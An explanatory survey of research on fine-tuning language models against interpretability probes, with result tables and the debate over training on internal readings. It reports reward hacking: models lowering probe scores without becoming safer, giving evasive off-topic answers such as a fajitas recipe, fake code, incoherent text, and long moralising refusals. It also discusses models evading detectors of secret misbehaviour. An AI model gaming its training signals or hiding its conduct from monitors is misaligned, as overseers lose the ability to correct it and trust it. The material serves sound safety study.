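In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to reply to toxic online comments. They fitted probes to predict, from the model's average activation over a reply, whether a text classifier would label the reply toxic. The model then wrote five replies to each comment, and the researchers used the one a probe scored least toxic as the preferred answer for DPO and the one it scored most toxic as the rejected answer.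 For comparison, they trained another copy of the model using the text classifier to choose the replies.

| Choices made by | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of probes used in training | AUROC of probes held back | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Average of ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

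Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. The text classifier also graded the final replies, which favoured the copy trained on its choices. With 100 test prompts, the gap between 11% and 14% is only three replies. Toxicity was hardest to read from the internal features of the model trained without a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing preferred answers by probe score creates training pressure to keep the features that the probes read. They ran each method only once and describe the results as noisy.

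In their other experiment, they trained the model to imitate the toxic comments, as a developer might when using unfiltered text. They added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the training loss and backpropagated through the probe. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without this penalty and to 35% with it. After training with the penalty, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without it, and newly fitted probes reached 0.973.

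The probe lost little accuracy and regained it when refitted, but the penalty had also achieved little. Wehner and Fritz suspect that training lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies together, which would not change AUROC.

### The probe loss

Libon and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which examined whether probes alone could make an unsafe model safe. They used Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B that they had modified to stop refusing requests.

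At each step, the model answers eight harmful and eight harmless requests. A probe gives every token of the answers a score z, which is above zero if the token reads as harmful. Training minimises

average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × (drift from the original model).

A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the total before averaging, one with a score of −0.5 adds 0.5, and one with a score of −1 or below adds nothing. Gradients pass back through the probe, so training can change the activations directly as well as the wording.

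The drift penalty applies only to ordinary, harmless exchanges. This protects the model's general ability, but it doesn't restrict how the model's responses to harmful requests can change to lower the probe's score. The researchers also tried a set of 16 probes that could detect nonlinear patterns. The set flags a token if any of the probes does, and the loss sums their penalties.

### Frozen and refitted probes

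Training against a frozen probe failed. The probe loss fell to zero, but the answers' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores harmful help from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose harmful answers have a probe score of 2 and harmless ones a score of −2. If training lowers every score by 3, they become −1 and −5, and the loss is zero even though the model's answers haven't changed. The two groups are still 4 apart, so a refitted probe can put its boundary between them again, and the harmful answers again incur a penalty. Libon and colleagues saw roughly this pattern, with the scores of both groups falling together.

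They therefore refitted the probes after every model update, using the current model's activations on the same 1,500 labelled answers. The table gives harmfulness on 40 requests that they did not use for training or for choosing which version of each model to test.

| Training | Mistral | Altered Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| DPO on 750 pairs of answers | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| One frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
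| One refitted probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Sixteen frozen probes | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Sixteen refitted probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The original Llama, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09. Fitting probes from scratch after every update worked about as well as continuing from the old ones, so the important thing is updating the probe as the model changes.

The researchers chose the least harmful version of each model that kept at least 95% of its average score on three tests of general ability. With 16 refitted probes, Llama's score rose from 61% to 62% on general knowledge and from 50% to 56% on school mathematics, but fell from 58% to 51% on following instructions. The mathematics and instruction tests had only 100 questions each, so those two changes could be due to chance.

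The new safety held up when the researchers started an answer with an agreeable phrase and let the model continue. The version trained against 16 refitted probes scored only 0.07 for harmfulness, compared with 0.59 for the original Llama. But ordinary further training on 400 harmless conversations raised that version's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama stayed almost unchanged, at 0.12, after the same training. A developer who used this method would therefore have to apply it last, or repeat it after any later training.

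### Honesty

Libon and colleagues used the same method to make Qwen3-14B more honest. They fitted the probes to honest answers and to deceptive answers that a model had given on instruction. They tested the trained model on 100 items from MASK, a benchmark in which a model first states its belief in response to a plain question and then answers under pressure to say something else. An answer counts as honest if it does not contradict the stated belief.

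Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one refitted probe, to 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and to 0.75 with 16 linear ones, with no loss of general ability. In one item, the user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented suppressed records and whistleblowers, while the trained model replied that the dinosaur was real and that no credible evidence suggested otherwise.

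These figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same 100 items to pick the most honest version of each model. It is encouraging that the improvement occurred on lies that the probes could not reliably detect. A new probe fitted to the instructed lies had an AUROC of only 0.73 on MASK before training and about 0.7 afterwards, so it would be a weak monitor for the lies on MASK.

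### A recipe in place of a refusal

When a user asked the retrained Llama for a tutorial on making a bomb, it explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This answer succeeds if the developers wanted only to keep dangerous instructions from the user. But the original Llama openly declined, so the user could see that it was refusing. If the retrained model mistook an innocent question for a harmful one, the user would get an irrelevant answer and no sign that the model had avoided the question.

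The versions that Libon and colleagues selected openly refused in at most 1% of responses. When asked for a script to mine cryptocurrency on someone else's computer, the model wrote code that looked right but relied on functions that do not exist. When asked about counterfeit money, it wrote about rivers and mountains. A large share of the responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text such as endlessly repeated phrases. Mistral's harmfulness score of 0.01 is therefore low partly because many of its responses were incoherent.

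Libon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe objective does not specify what a good response looks like. The broken text is clearly reward hacking, but the fajitas are a borderline case.

In the honesty experiment, however, the answers stayed coherent and relevant. Qwen already answered honestly when it wasn't pressured, so training could probably reinforce that behavior. The altered Llama had lost its habit of refusing, and the probe loss gave it no examples to learn a new one from.

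### Reading the harm from a frozen copy

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with the same models, data and drift penalty, but used the harm reading as a reward. They froze a copy of the original model, took the difference between its mean activations on harmful and safe answers, and then ran the policy's output through it. Each token's penalty combined the harm reading at that token with the readings at later tokens, which were weighted less the further away they were. As in the number puzzle, training could change the score only by changing what the policy wrote, because the activations came from the frozen copy.

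The table gives the results for Mistral. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Training | Harmfulness | Harmless requests answered | Other harmless requests answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| DPO on StrongREJECT's choices | 0.25 | 92% | 91% | 0.86 |
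| Probe loss, refitted probe | 0.16 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward from the frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |

Llama's harmfulness also fell to 0.01 with the frozen copy, compared with 0.19 with the probe loss. But the models trained with the frozen copy refused more of the harmless requests, 14–20% compared with 2–10% for those trained with the probe loss.

The selection rule partly determined this trade-off. Fel and colleagues chose the least harmful version of each model that answered at least 80% of one set of harmless requests, and the chosen version of Mistral answered exactly 80%. It failed to answer a third of the harmless requests that they had not used to choose it. A developer who cared more about users with harmless requests would choose a different version and accept more harm.

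The results depended heavily on which parts were frozen. A frozen probe applied to the changing policy left harmfulness at 0.53–0.62, much as Libon and colleagues had found. A frozen direction in a frozen copy of the model lowered it to below 0.05 within 10 to 20 updates. Refitting the probe on the changing policy lowered it to 0.05–0.07 after 50 updates, but by then the models answered only 36–52% of the harmless requests.

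That last result seems to conflict with the finding by Libon and colleagues that their selected models refused at most 6% of harmless requests. They chose earlier or gentler versions to protect general ability. They also counted refusals, whereas Fel and colleagues counted requests answered, and a garbled reply may be neither a refusal nor an answer.

Harmfulness also depended on the type of direction used in the reward. When the model was given an agreeable start to its answer, harmfulness was 0.02–0.04 with the difference of means and at least 0.31 with probes, even though all of them were applied to the frozen copy. This fits the earlier distinction between the direction that best detects a concept and the direction along which the concept changes.

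### When the reading rewards lectures

Fel and colleagues then continued training for 400 updates with Mistral and 1,000 with Llama. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01, and the original probe still separated harmful from safe answers well, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86. But the answers to harmful requests had grown to the maximum length and consisted of moralising or strings of refusals. When asked for a defamatory article, Mistral wrote that it was not a lawyer and strongly condemned illegal activities, then continued with similar statements. Llama produced phrases about ethics and legal advice that no longer formed sentences. The models answered only 40% and 58% of the harmless requests.

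This is reward hacking of a concept reading, because the developers wanted a useful assistant that declines to cause harm, but the proxy measured only how far the text was from harm. Suppose a brief, polite refusal has an average harm reading of −2 and a long condemnation of crime has −4. The condemnation is no safer for the user and much more tiresome, but it earns twice the reward. Since a projection has no natural lower limit, training can keep pushing the model toward text with even lower harm readings.

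The reading was more or less right, because a lecture is harmless. A more accurate probe would have helped with the earlier reading c + 0.2s, but it would not help here, because harmlessness is only one part of a good answer. StrongREJECT could not reveal the problem either, since it also gives a low score to any answer without harmful help. Fel and colleagues noticed it by reading the answers and counting how many harmless requests the models still answered. They conclude that training would still need a limit on drift or length to restrain optimization of the score.

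### The dispute over training on internal readings

Many safety researchers think that developers should never train on such readings. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who warns, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls training on interpretability "the Most Forbidden Technique". Under Mowshowitz's rule, developers train only on a model's final output and use methods of examining how the model produced it only to catch misbehaviour.

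The argument is most persuasive for misbehaviour that outputs don't reveal. Suppose a developer penalises internal signs that a model is secretly working against its developers, and the signs disappear. The model may have stopped, or it may be continuing in a way the detector misses, and its outputs may look the same in both cases. A developer who had trained only on outputs could still use the detector to check whether the model was working against them. Fel and colleagues cite several studies in which models learned to evade detectors of this kind.

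Commercial incentives make the objection stronger. In a reply to *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (Nanda, 2026), one critic predicts that if a method seemed to stop reward hacking, companies would adopt it without first showing that an independent detector still worked. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, expects adoption to be slow because the method would complicate the systems that train the largest models. According to another reply, the work would take a few days.

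Nanda defends this research on the grounds that all training puts pressure on some proxy. Rewarding good outputs may also teach a model only to look good, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow pressure on behaviour but forbid it on internals. Some goals may be easier to specify internally, such as ensuring that a model doesn't behave well only because it is being watched. A detector that can be fooled is still good enough when an honest solution is within reach, as long as fooling the detector is harder than learning that solution.

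Internal readings can become inaccurate even when training does not use them. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes an experiment in which ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, cut the AUROC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe fitted to the task still detected the cheating perfectly. Developers who follow Mowshowitz's rule would therefore have to re-test their detectors after training.

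Byrnes accepts the rule for language models but defends an exception modelled on the brain. A person can feel distress on believing that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn a belief into a reward. In Byrnes's account, that reward changes what the person wants without directly changing the belief, so the brain does not learn to hide the belief. A frozen copy gives a language model a similar separation. Byrnes concedes that the brain-like design has the same weakness as the frozen copy, because the reward will still reinforce any behaviour the detector misses.

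Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a possible compromise, which is to train with some tools and test with others. This works only if the two sets of tools do not make the same mistakes, which is hard to establish. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes looked very different, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, but they had all learned from the same text classifier's labels and so could share its mistakes.

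Supporters of the research also disagree about refitting probes during training. Nanda worries more about refitted probes than frozen ones, because repeated refitting may push a model towards representations that no probe can read. After training against a frozen probe, developers can probably fit a new one. But when updates passed through the probe, refitting made the method work.

The results so far are better than Nanda feared. Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to their trained models and reached AUROCs of 0.85–0.90 for harm, compared with 0.88–0.89 before training. Fel and colleagues kept training Mistral on the probe loss for 400 updates, refitting probes throughout. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it usually scored safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones, but new linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02–0.04 higher, so there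 was little sign that the model had moved the concept into a form that linear probes miss.

Those runs were short, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers could also label harmful and dishonest text, fit new probes to it, and read the models' answers to see whether training had worked. For a model that concealed its aims, they would have few reliable examples to label, and they might not be able to tell from its answers which probe was accurate.
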